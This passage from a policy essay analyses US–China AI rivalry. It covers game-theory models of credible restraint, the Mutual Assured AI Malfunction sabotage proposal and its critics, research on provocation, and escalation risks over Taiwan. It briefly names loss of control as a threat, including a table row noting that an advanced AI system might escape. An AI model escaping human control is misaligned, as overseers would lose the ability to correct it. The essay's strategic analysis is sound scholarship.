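Public pledges are the most familiar of these, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. Congress could make such a promise harder to break by demanding a say before any first strike, provided it drafted the law carefully. A 2014 bill covered only combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, so it might not apply to an AI-enabled strike that involved no soldiers and was over in hours. China would have the same problem if it were ahead, and it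 has fewer domestic institutions able to hold its leaders to a promise. Many American officials still doubt the pledge it has maintained since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first.

Reducible costs rely less on public opinion. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host would destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. An American government strong enough to overpower its rivals might be able to retake the chips, though it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked. It might also be so rich by then that it would not care about losing them.

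Foreclosure guarantees would reassure a rival most but are the hardest to achieve. One such guarantee would be to build an AI system that refuses to help design new superweapons, even if the government operating it asks. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away. A rival would also need to know that no secret data centre held another model without the restriction. Even a system that helped only with ordinary science might make discoveries that engineers could turn into weapons, or help build a successor that didn't refuse.

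### Why an aggressive state would pay too

To illustrate Patell and Guest's model, suppose that peace is worth 0 to each side, a preventive war is worth −20 to each, and being trampled is worth −100 to the rival. An aggressive leader would gain 50 from trampling the rival, and a restrained leader would gain nothing. The rival does not know which kind of leader it faces.

Suppose the leader tries to reassure the rival with a sunk cost. A restrained leader would give up as much as 20, because avoiding the war saves it that much. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 70, because it would avoid the same war and then gain 50 by exploiting the rival. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one, so the rival learns nothing when the leader accepts a sunk cost. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

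Sunk costs can work better for making threats credible than for making promises of restraint credible. A state that is bluffing doesn't want the war it threatens, so it has less to gain from an expensive show of resolve than a state that means it. But when a state promises not to exploit a decisive advantage, an aggressive state has the most to gain from being believed.

Tying hands instead works by penalizing a leader that breaks its promise. If an aggressive leader would gain 50 by trampling the rival but lose 60 for breaking the promise, it would end up 10 worse off than if it kept the promise. Both kinds of leader would then make the promise, and the rival could rely on it without knowing which kind it faced. But the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from trampling. If AI raised that gain from 50 to 500, a penalty of 60 would no longer deter an aggressive leader.

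The rival also has to consider future leaders. Let *p* be the chance that the leader will turn aggressive and trample it after all. Waiting then costs the rival *p* × 100 on average, and attacking now costs it 20, so it waits only if

*p* ≤ 20/100 = 20%

In Patell and Guest's version, any leader that turns aggressive is certain to attack. That is too pessimistic if the penalty is still in place, because a penalty larger than the gain from attacking would also deter a newly aggressive leader. The danger comes from leaders that want domination so much that the penalty no longer deters them.

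### How uncertainty helps

Patell and Guest think the promise becomes easier to make when the rival is unsure what will happen. The rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that Washington would use it. Suppose it puts these chances at 60%, 70% and 60%, and will attack if the overall risk of all three happening is above 20%. That risk is 60% × 70% × 60%, or about 25%, so it attacks. If modest measures, such as public pledges and stronger congressional oversight, lowered the last figure to 40%, the risk would fall to about 17% and the rival would wait. If the rival were certain of the first two, Washington would have to lower the last figure to 20%.

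The promise may not need to last forever, since a rival that expects to catch up within ten years needs reassurance only until then. Regular talks can help by giving the rival fresh evidence of what the current leaders want. But some gestures could backfire. For example, a sudden pledge about AI-designed weapons might suggest that such weapons were close.

Shared benefits would help in the same way, by giving the rival something to lose if it attacked. If peace with a leader that kept its word were worth 20 to the rival instead of 0, the rival would tolerate a risk of up to 33% that the leader would break its word.

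The result depends heavily on how much the rival would lose by attacking. If it would lose 80 in a war with a nuclear-armed leader, it would wait unless it thought the chance of being trampled was above 80%, and it would hardly need a promise. It would lose much less through sabotage. If it would lose only 5 by launching a cyberattack on the leader's data centres, and this worked just as well as a war, it would go ahead at any risk above 5%. Measures that brought the risk down to 17% would prevent the war but not the sabotage.

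## Threats to sabotage a superintelligence project

The best-known proposal for preventing a race to superintelligence relies on sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states will disable a rival's project rather than let the rival dominate them, and argue that this prospect can deter states from seeking dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025.

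### From spying to open attack

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter "destabilizing" projects, meaning bids for a decisive strategic advantage. Such a project alarms other states because its developer could use superintelligence to dominate them, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone, including the developer.

The clearest trigger for sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. The paper's example is an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person and is copied 10,000 times. Using AI to help human researchers, as the leading laboratories already do, would not count.

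A worried state would begin by spying on the project. It could then turn to covert sabotage, which the developer might mistake for an ordinary fault, and then to plainly hostile cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. The highest level of escalation is attacking targets unrelated to AI.

Disabling a rival's superintelligence project is a form of denial, unlike attacking unrelated targets, which is punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would rather attack such a project than risk subjugation, so announcing that it will attack is a warning, not a threat. Most of their critics doubt that a state would prefer to attack, at least if the attack could start a war.

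### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as the "default", meaning states are already in this position whether or not they sign an agreement. They argue that big AI projects are too exposed to protect. Putting a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders or hackers could still sabotage it. Keeping out a superpower's spies would take years and drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of research staff at most American AI companies. A developer must therefore expect sabotage as soon as any rival finds its project intolerable.

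"Superintelligence Strategy" also recommends ways to strengthen deterrence through the threat of sabotage. Governments would tell each other how they would escalate, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, and improve their ability to disrupt projects without using missiles. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. The inspectors might be AI systems that examined a site and reported only whether it was complying, without revealing its secrets. States would also agree not to fortify their projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. The arrangement is meant to buy time for better verification, and eventually a joint off-switch,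 rather than to last for decades.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that the paper blurs the prediction and the recommendation. A defender of the paper conceded in a reply under their article that the paper could have been clearer. The difference matters because either claim could be true without the other. For example, states might well sabotage each other's projects and start a nuclear war by doing so, in which case encouraging them would be a mistake. Delaney points out that the recommendation depends on how bad such a war would be, how much a delay would improve the chances of aligning superintelligence, and how one values a future shared with China against one that the United States dominates.

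### Would China act, and would the United States back down?

Delaney tests the prediction by breaking it into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The claims are that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, that China therefore attacks American projects, and that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

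Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China will come to fear such a loss, which could mean the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China's standing as a great power. China watches American AI closely, and an acceleration lasting months or years would give it time to notice. But Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, says that most reports of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. An American lead of a few months, as in most of 2026, gives Beijing reason to think it can catch up, though with fewer chips it might struggle even if it stole the best American model. The 70% estimate therefore looks high on present evidence,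 but Chinese views could change quickly if automated research began to widen that lead.

If China has this fear, Delaney thinks there is about a 60% chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months. Few governments value anything above their own survival, and China would have trouble believing an American promise of restraint. But it would have to worry about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that an American nuclear policy review in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China could also steal the American model, which would narrow the gap without destroying anything. It would probably try theft and covert disruption long before it used missiles, and it is unclear whether those first steps would delay American AI by six months.

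Delaney thinks there is about a 60% chance that the United States would back down under such attacks. American voters have shown little interest in world domination and would presumably prefer to avoid a nuclear war. Washington could also present a slowdown as a safety decision. But it might think China was bluffing, or be unwilling to look weak. It would also need assurance that the attacks would end if it complied, which China could hardly give while still racing ahead itself. Delaney expects that a China frightened enough to attack would also accept limits on its own AI, which seems plausible if both sides can check the limits.

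Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%. The result is sensitive to small changes, since lowering each estimate by ten points gives 15% and raising each by ten gives 39%. It may also leave out the cases in which the threat works best, because Delaney's middle claim requires China to attack and cause a delay, while a fully successful threat would lead the United States to hold back before anyone attacked.

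### Seeing the danger in time

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that a foreign government could tell when to sabotage a rival's project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software flaws, and that a finished model can gain new abilities from better tools. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to allow inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs to see a project before it can credibly threaten to punish what happens there.

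Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least includes measures to improve visibility. Intelligence agencies would readily spy on rival laboratories, and most laboratories guard their secrets badly.

A policy of attacking suspicious projects makes mistakes about them more harmful, though MAIM did not create the problem of misidentifying them. Suppose a government watches 20 foreign projects, one of which is an intelligence recursion. Its analysts recognise a real recursion 80% of the time and raise a false alarm over 10% of the other projects. On average they will raise 0.8 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about 70% of their alarms will be false.

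Governments sometimes act on bad intelligence. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a language model to write an intelligence report that spring. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Judging what a foreign AI model can do would be harder than identifying a ship's cargo.

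A related complaint is that MAIM has no clear red line. A developer can automate its research a little at a time, so that no single step seems to justify a conflict. Abecassis adds that drawing the line at a full recursion would be very late, because the recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months or years, and that governments could agree on earlier lines once they had inspections. They also say that a vague line can deter. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how severe the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold.

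This comparison is weaker than it seems, because everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas a laboratory that had gone from automating 80% of its research to 90% might look much the same from outside. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state could use small acts of sabotage to show what it would not tolerate. But the victim would have to recognise them as sabotage, and covert sabotage is useful because the victim may blame an ordinary fault.

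### Can sabotage stop a determined state?

Even a well-timed attack may only slow a project down. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one if something goes wrong. By Abecassis's account, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, he has often seen the American and Chinese teams covertly sabotage each other and both carry on at a slower pace. Games are weak evidence, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who favour deterrence over racing in *Against racing to AGI*, also think it implausible that sabotage would halt progress for good.

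Slowing a project may not be enough to deter it when the prize is so large. Suppose superintelligence is worth 1,000 to a state and the project costs 100. If sabotage would destroy the project with probability *s*, going ahead is worth

(1 − *s*) × 1,000 − 100

This is positive unless *s* is above 90%, so sabotage has to be almost certain to work. If the rival would also do 500 worth of other damage whenever it stopped the project, going ahead is worth

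(1 − *s*) × 1,000 − 500 × *s* − 100

The state would then hold back if *s* were above 60%. Adding punishment strengthens the threat but also makes a wider war more likely, so Abecassis considers punishment the more dangerous kind of deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that expects sabotage must spend money on protection instead of research, and it may avoid the methods that frighten its rivals most. This is a fair defence of a more modest aim, but a delay makes superintelligence safer only if somebody uses the time to work on safety, and two governments attacking each other's laboratories would find it hard to do that together.

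Developers can also make sabotage harder by spreading their computing over many sites or moving it underground. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if projects become resistant to everything short of physical attack, missile strikes would be the only threat left, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

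Hendrycks and Khoja answer that heavy fortification would be slow and expensive, and that a state which insisted on it would reveal its hostile intentions. It would indeed be slow and expensive, at least for now. But it is risky to treat fortification as a sign of hostility, because a laboratory has good reasons to protect itself from criminals and terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this, and want security good enough to stop terrorists but not superpowers. But an American government seems very unlikely to tell its companies to stay vulnerable to Chinese intelligence.

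Rivals may still doubt the threat, because it involves bombing a data centre to stop a normal commercial activity. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand the stakes, and they point out that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They deny that MAIM is coercive, because they see sabotage as self-defence against an aggressive bid for dominance. It is still a threat in Baldwin's sense, because developers expect to be left alone, and they will probably react to it as one.

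Delaney suggests that gradual escalation would make the threat more believable, as do Hendrycks and Khoja, but this is true only of its milder forms. Governments already hack each other, so a threat of covert disruption is easy to believe, but such disruption is unlikely to stop a determined state. Threats of attacks that might stop one are hard to believe, because those attacks could lead to nuclear war.

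### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, and find that MAIM clearly lacks four of them and may lack the rest.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear attack | No agreed level of AI progress |
| Visibility | Governments can see missiles coming | A project may be hidden or its abilities unclear |
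| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI could help an attacker pass for someone else |
| Ability to respond survives a first strike | Very likely | Unknown |
| The response works | Very likely | Uncertain, and developers can rebuild |
| The technology stays under control | Weapons do not launch themselves | An advanced AI system might escape |
| Both sides understand the situation | Yes | Not yet |

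Hendrycks and Khoja object that nuclear deterrence is the wrong standard for judging MAIM. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it is finished. So the saboteur does not need to survive a first strike, and a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. They add that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though real conditions have often strained its assumptions.

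They are right about the first strike and partly right about attribution. Sabotage from an unknown source may deter a developer, but the developer cannot negotiate with an unknown attacker or learn what would make the attacks stop. The lack of a red line and poor visibility remain problems even for a threat of pre-emption.

Mazarr's more basic criticism is that MAIM requires both sides to stay permanently ready to strike first, whereas nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to gain by striking first, since the other could still strike back. In an earlier commentary, he and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

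A closer parallel is the use of force to keep a state from getting nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do it, even though China had no bomb until 1964.

### Restraint and resilience instead of sabotage

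Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and back the promise by being open about their plans. Each would also improve its intelligence on the other's progress and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would become more resilient by dispersing and defending AI infrastructure and by preparing hospitals, power grids and the public for AI-assisted attacks and accidents. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, and draw on developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

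This advice contradicts MAIM, which treats a well-defended project as a provocation. The disagreement is largely about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects a thousand small steps, with AI far ahead in some fields and ordinary in others, and long waits while people test discoveries and build factories. A state would then never have to choose between striking and being conquered. If a recursion instead produced a large lead within months, a promise not to attack would be very hard to keep, and a dispersed project would be harder for a frightened rival to watch. Mazarr accepts that a single dramatic threshold could change the calculation.

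Steady investment can also raise tensions, because each government may see its own spending as insurance and the other's as racing. The rest of Mazarr's advice is easier to accept, since a power grid that can withstand AI-assisted hacking is useful no matter who the attacker is.

Abecassis would keep deterrence but draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Other governments can observe factories and big data centres far more easily than a model's abilities. However, a country would have to give up much more, losing many of the benefits of advanced AI as well as the danger.

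Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state even without threats. If so, the two countries mostly need a way to check on each other, and threats would matter only as a penalty for cheating.

### What governments had done by late 2026

No government had publicly threatened to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project by early December 2026. Mazarr saw no sign that Washington or Beijing was thinking in those terms. This is weak evidence against the claim that MAIM already describes the world, since states may not yet have come close to the point that would trigger sabotage. Governments may also have secret plans for sabotage, but these cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about them.

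The idea has at least entered policy debate in Washington. In August CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examined how human-level AI might affect competition with China. At an event on 3 September, Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a former White House official, called on the US government to consider diplomatic, espionage, cyber and physical measures, according to a Malaysian commentary, Aliran's *Washington's AI insecurity is edging the world towards catastrophe* (2026). He also wanted agencies to work out what intelligence would justify such steps. This was advice from outside government, but foreign readers may not distinguish it from government policy, as the commentary's headline shows.

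In April 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards named OpenAI's Stargate campus, an AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, as a possible target. Tarre (2026), in *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus*, quotes a general threatening to attack it if the United States struck Iranian power plants. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) says that Iran had already struck commercial data centres. A state at war may well attack such sites, but Iran was threatening retaliation and made no demand about AI.

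### Deterring attacks on one's own projects

A country that leads in AI has to think about MAIM as a potential target of sabotage. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society rank a national AI deterrence strategy among the ten most important priorities for AI security, but not among the ten most cost-effective. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security, though this proposal would mainly be carried out by governments.

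Gekker and colleagues say the United States has made no clear commitment about how it would respond if another state stole a model or sabotaged a data centre. Private companies own most of the likely targets, and no government office is responsible for making such a commitment. They propose a detailed, mostly secret policy to guide officials, together with a short, less specific public statement. Possible responses include sanctions and diplomatic penalties. Companies would need to know what help they could expect and what they would have to do in return.

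Such a policy has its own problems. American agencies can usually identify who carried out a major cyberattack, but often cannot prove it in public without revealing how they know. A firm public commitment might force the United States to escalate over a minor incident, while a vague one might not deter anybody. Declaring certain data centres to be strategic assets could also show an enemy which ones to attack.

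The policy would also work against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney describe a more extreme version, in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its projects and hides their progress. If China believed the promise, it would be less likely to attack, but also less able to stop an American project it thought might destroy it. A narrower policy could punish theft and sabotage while allowing inspections, which would give China another way to learn whether it was in danger.

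### What the threat could deter

A threat of sabotage is most likely to deter a large, visible government project. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme to build human-level AI on the model of the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues picture it as a desert compound that satellites could easily observe. A government planning one would have to plan for years of interference, and might decide that a slower or shared project was a better investment. The threat might also discourage a laboratory from openly handing all its research to AI, or persuade a government to accept inspections so that nobody attacked its harmless projects by mistake.

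The threat would be much less effective against steady progress by many companies, or against better algorithms, which leave little that satellites can detect. A secret project might even benefit from the threat if its open competitors held back. And a state close to superintelligence would have a reason to hurry because, as Mazarr points out, whoever finished first could prevent the other side from attacking.

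An agreement between the United States and China would not remove the danger of sabotage. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot compete in AI by other means. Russia would also have fewer AI projects of its own to lose if others retaliated by sabotaging them.

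## How threats can provoke escalation

Governments use threats to weaken a rival's resolve, but threats sometimes strengthen it. Political scientists call it provocation when the threat or harm itself makes the target more willing to resist. In the first embargo example, the rival stopped its project because stopping cost $30 billion and avoided $80 billion in expected harm. If the threat also made giving way so humiliating that the rival's leaders would pay $60 billion to avoid the humiliation, stopping would cost them $90 billion, which is more than the expected harm, and they would continue.

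### A collision over the East China Sea

Many historical cases look like provocation. In the XYZ Affair of the 1790s, French agents demanded bribes from American diplomats, and an outraged American public adopted the slogan "Millions for defense but not one cent for tribute". But a worsening dispute will usually produce some hostile act before a war, so people may blame the act for a war that would have happened anyway.

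To separate the two, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, ran a survey experiment with 1,761 Americans in February 2016. Everyone read about a tense dispute over whether American forces may operate in the East China Sea. One group read only this, while another also read that a Chinese aircraft had shot down an American one and killed the pilot. The table shows how many people in each group would accept various sacrifices to uphold the American claim.

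| Participants willing to | No incident | Aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Use military force | 40% | 64% |
| Accept at least a low risk of war | 42% | 58% |
| Accept some economic cost | 57% | 66% |
| Accept some American military deaths | 27% | 38% |

The attack had six to ten times the effect of telling participants that American forces in the area were superior rather than inferior to China's.

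Participants who read about the attack rated China's intentions as more aggressive, and that alone might explain their response. Two other groups therefore read about a Chinese pilot making dangerously close passes. In one version the aircraft collided on the third pass, killing the American pilot, and in the other they narrowly missed. China behaved in almost the same way in both, and participants drew the same conclusions about its intentions. Yet 58% supported using force after the collision, compared with 46% after the near miss. Willingness to bear economic costs was also higher after the collision, at 66% compared with 58%. Tolerance for deaths and for the risk of war were also higher, but by less, and chance could explain those differences.

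A final group read that an American pilot had died in a storm while on patrol in the same area. They were no more willing to stand firm than those who read about no incident, which suggests that a loss alone does not make people want to press on so that it won't have been in vain.

Dafoe and colleagues think the best explanation is reputation and honour. A state that backs down after someone has harmed it may invite more challenges, and many cultures expect retaliation whether or not it brings any benefit. Participants who read about the attack or the collision gave more weight to punishing China and less to avoiding a costly conflict. The evidence for reputation is weaker, because the collision did not clearly make participants think more of America's reputation was at stake than the near miss did. Anger and honour probably mattered more than calculation.

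The experiment measured what people said they would support a few minutes after reading a story. None of the stories contained an explicit demand backed by a threat, so the study is better evidence about the effects of harm than about the effects of threats. Peace Science Digest's *Threatened or Actual Harm Can Provoke an Adversary Rather Than Coerce Them* goes too far in concluding from this study that threats and force do not often work.

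It is therefore most relevant to sabotage. A missile strike that killed engineers at a data centre would resemble the shooting down of the aircraft. Covert sabotage that the victim mistook for an ordinary fault would be more like the storm, and would neither provoke nor deter anyone.

### Resisting control for its own sake

Threats can also provoke people who have no reputation to defend. *A 50-Year Review of Psychological Reactance Theory* (Rosenberg and Siegel, 2018) defines reactance as the drive to restore one's freedom when something threatens or removes it. A teenager who had no plans to go out may want to go once a parent forbids it.

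Powers and Altman (2023) apply this idea to international threats in *The Psychology of Coercion Failure*. Their experiments compare how people respond to a coercive threat with how they respond to a similar choice, with similar consequences, that no one is trying to force. People resist more when they are being coerced. A government that weighed only the consequences would treat the two choices alike.

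Forceful wording may also make a rival more resistant. PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* describes an analysis of 35 studies with 10,658 participants. However, health advice carries no punishment, and governments usually take longer to make a decision than a person reading such advice. Officials may calm down or talk each other out of a rash response, but they may also encourage each other to stand firm.

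If reactance is the problem, threatening a rival in private will not entirely solve it. Privacy spares the rival's leaders a public humiliation, but they still know that someone is trying to control them.

### Public anger in China

The Chinese government pays attention to public anger. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan, 2022) notes that in 2018 the government asked for the public's views on how to answer American tariff threats, then cited public opinion to justify retaliating. In three survey experiments in China between 2019 and 2021, reminding participants of American trade barriers reduced their support for free trade. Two similar experiments on technology policy gave the same result. A wish to hit back at the United States explained only a small part of the change. Participants also became less keen on trade in general, so pressure from one country may make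 the public warier of cooperating with any country.

Chinese leaders can increase the public pressure on themselves to act tough. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, found that leaders who remind the public of foreign provocations face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. But Weiss, in *Public Opinion and Escalation in the East and South China Sea*, found that Chinese internet users approved of tough talk even when no tough action followed. The findings may differ because expressing determination can satisfy people, while dwelling on an insult gives them a reason to want revenge.

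Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026) surveyed 2,506 Chinese adults between October 2025 and January 2026 for *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade*. In a new trade war, 62% would want their government to retaliate even if this hurt China's own economy. Asked how China should respond to continued American restrictions on chips, 40% chose limiting rare earth exports, 35% investing more in Chinese chips and 21% buying through third countries. Only 4% chose negotiation. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the restrictions caused these views, but it gives Washington little reason to hope that public opinion would push Beijing to give way. Yet 57% expected an eventual trade agreement that was fair to both sides, which suggests that people object less to a deal than to a one-sided concession.

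People can also support standing firm without wanting war. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) reports that mainland Chinese support military build-ups in response to Japan and South Korea but are "not willing to militarily intervene in active conflicts". These attitudes seem more likely to lead to an arms race than to war.

### How a threat can start a race

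When a government threatens a rival to stop it from building advanced AI, the rival may conclude that the government wants to be the only one with such AI, and that it therefore needs its own more urgently. If the rival speeds up, the government sees its fears confirmed and threatens more. This is a version of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe.

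Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* argued that the security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI comes close to meeting the second condition. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observe that AI's military and civilian uses often look identical, and that telling them apart would require access to a country's military and commercial secrets.

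Threats can also lead a rival to skip safety checks. Suppose a laboratory could spend six months testing a new model before using it, and skipping the tests carries a 5% chance of an accident. The country's leaders expect the model to protect them from attack, so waiting leaves them exposed for six months. An attack would do as much harm as an accident. If the leaders see a 2% chance of an attack in that time, they run the tests. If a foreign threat raises the chance to 10%, they skip the tests. The government that made the threat then faces a greater risk of an accident that could harm it too.

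A threatened rival may also hide its work. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack increased Saddam Hussein's commitment to getting a bomb. If AI developers hid their work, foreign governments would have to guess at their progress. Sarah Kreps suggests that a fast but open race might be safer than a slow and opaque one, because each side would know what to expect. Brundage disagrees because he thinks speed itself leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. But both arguments count against threats that drive a rival into secrecy.

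A country that fears a disarming strike might also speed up its nuclear decisions. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated launch decisions could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. They add that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its networks had been compromised, so both sides could expect to win.

How much a threat speeds up a rival's AI development depends on how fast the rival was already moving. If China is not yet racing to superintelligence, as Rendall and colleagues believe, it has room to speed up, but greater determination would not by itself give it more chips. A country short of computing power might respond to a threat by moving chips from consumer services to its most advanced models, or by spending more on its own chip industry, which would take years to produce results.

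### Why a state might fight before it weakens

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains that a war can start even if both sides are calm and know all the facts, because a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to be generous later.

Suppose two states divide benefits worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. They can share the benefits peacefully or fight over them. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, and the war does damage worth 10 to each side. The first state would have a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but only 10% next year, because its rival will have advanced AI by then.

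If the first state fights now, it has a 70% chance of winning 200 and loses 10 by fighting, so war is worth 130 to it. If it waits, its rival will be able to get 80 next year by fighting (90% of 100, minus 10), so the rival will leave it no more than 20. Even if the rival handed over all 100 this year, the first state would end up with at most 120, which is less than the 130 it expects from war, so it attacks.

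Yet both would prefer to war a deal that gave the first state 135 over the two years and the rival 65. The rival gets only 50 from a war now, because a 30% chance of 200 is worth 60 and the war costs 10. But under the deal the rival would have to hand over at least 35 next year, when it could keep more by fighting, and nobody can enforce a promise to hand it over.

The result depends on how large and fast the shift is. If the first state's chance of winning fell only to 50%, it could count on getting at least 40 next year. A generous payment this year could bring its total to 140, and it would not attack. It would also not attack if fighting cost it 60 instead of 10, because attacking would then be worth only 80, and it would rather take 100 this year and accept whatever came next. A verified agreement not to build the AI would also prevent an attack, because the balance of power would not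 shift.

Denial can create the same pressure to fight. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil to restrain its expansion in Asia. Japan's leaders expected to run short of fuel, so they attacked while their fleet could still fight. A country that expected chip restrictions to leave it permanently behind in AI could reason the same way.

### Would leaders attack over AI?

According to a RAND analysis by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, a preventive attack to stop a rival's AI makes sense to leaders only if they expect the AI to do them great harm, think an attack would prevent that harm, and believe they could bear the consequences. Burdette and Demelash think it unlikely that leaders would be confident enough about all three at once.

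Even a badly frightened government might decide that an attack was not worthwhile. Suppose its leaders see a 50% chance that a rival's AI will do them 100 units of harm. Bombing the rival's data centres would lower that chance to 40%, because the rival would keep its researchers and could rebuild. The attack would therefore reduce the expected harm by 10 units. The leaders would hold back if they expected the war that followed to do them more harm than that, as they probably would against a nuclear-armed rival.

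Others think an attack is more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence rather than risk being dominated. Brundage warns that a state which believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons may feel an "imperative to strike first". Its leaders would weigh the harm of a war against losing all ability to defend themselves, and might accept much worse odds of success.

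Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an attack. Covert hacking of a laboratory is far more likely than a missile strike, and most reasons for doubting a preventive war do not apply to hacking. Burdette and Demelash have the better case on open attack for now, because the American lead is small enough for China to hope to close it, and gradual progress gives neither side a clear last chance to act. An unexpected breakthrough that quickly widened the gap would weaken both points, particularly if the leading country had spent the previous years making threats.

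### A crisis over Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely place for a dispute over AI to become a military conflict. American AI companies depend on its chip factories, while American export controls keep many of the best chips from China. A blockade or invasion of Taiwan could therefore slow American AI without an attack on American data centres. The controls also reduce what China would lose if the factories stopped working.

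AI is unlikely to be Beijing's main reason for going to war over Taiwan. The Communist Party's claim to the island is decades older than the chip industry, and a war could harm the party far more than a lag in AI would. China would also lose the less advanced chips it still buys from Taiwan, and probably much of its foreign trade. But if its leaders were already considering force, the belief that the United States would soon have an unbeatable lead in AI might make them act sooner.

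Misunderstanding is probably a greater danger than a deliberate plan. China might hold military exercises near Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, and Washington might send ships because it fears for its chip supply. Beijing could take the ships as support for Taiwanese independence, and aircraft from the two sides would begin flying close together, as in the experiment by Dafoe and colleagues. A collision could then kill a pilot, and the death could replace chips as the main subject of the dispute.

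Surveys in Taiwan suggest that pressure can also backfire outside an experiment. Between 2016 and 2020, three surveys (2016, 2019 and 2020) showed growing support for siding with the United States and Japan against China as Chinese coercion increased. This may be partly because people learned more about Chinese intentions, an explanation the collision experiment was designed to exclude, but either way Beijing faces more support for its rivals.

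### What dampens escalation

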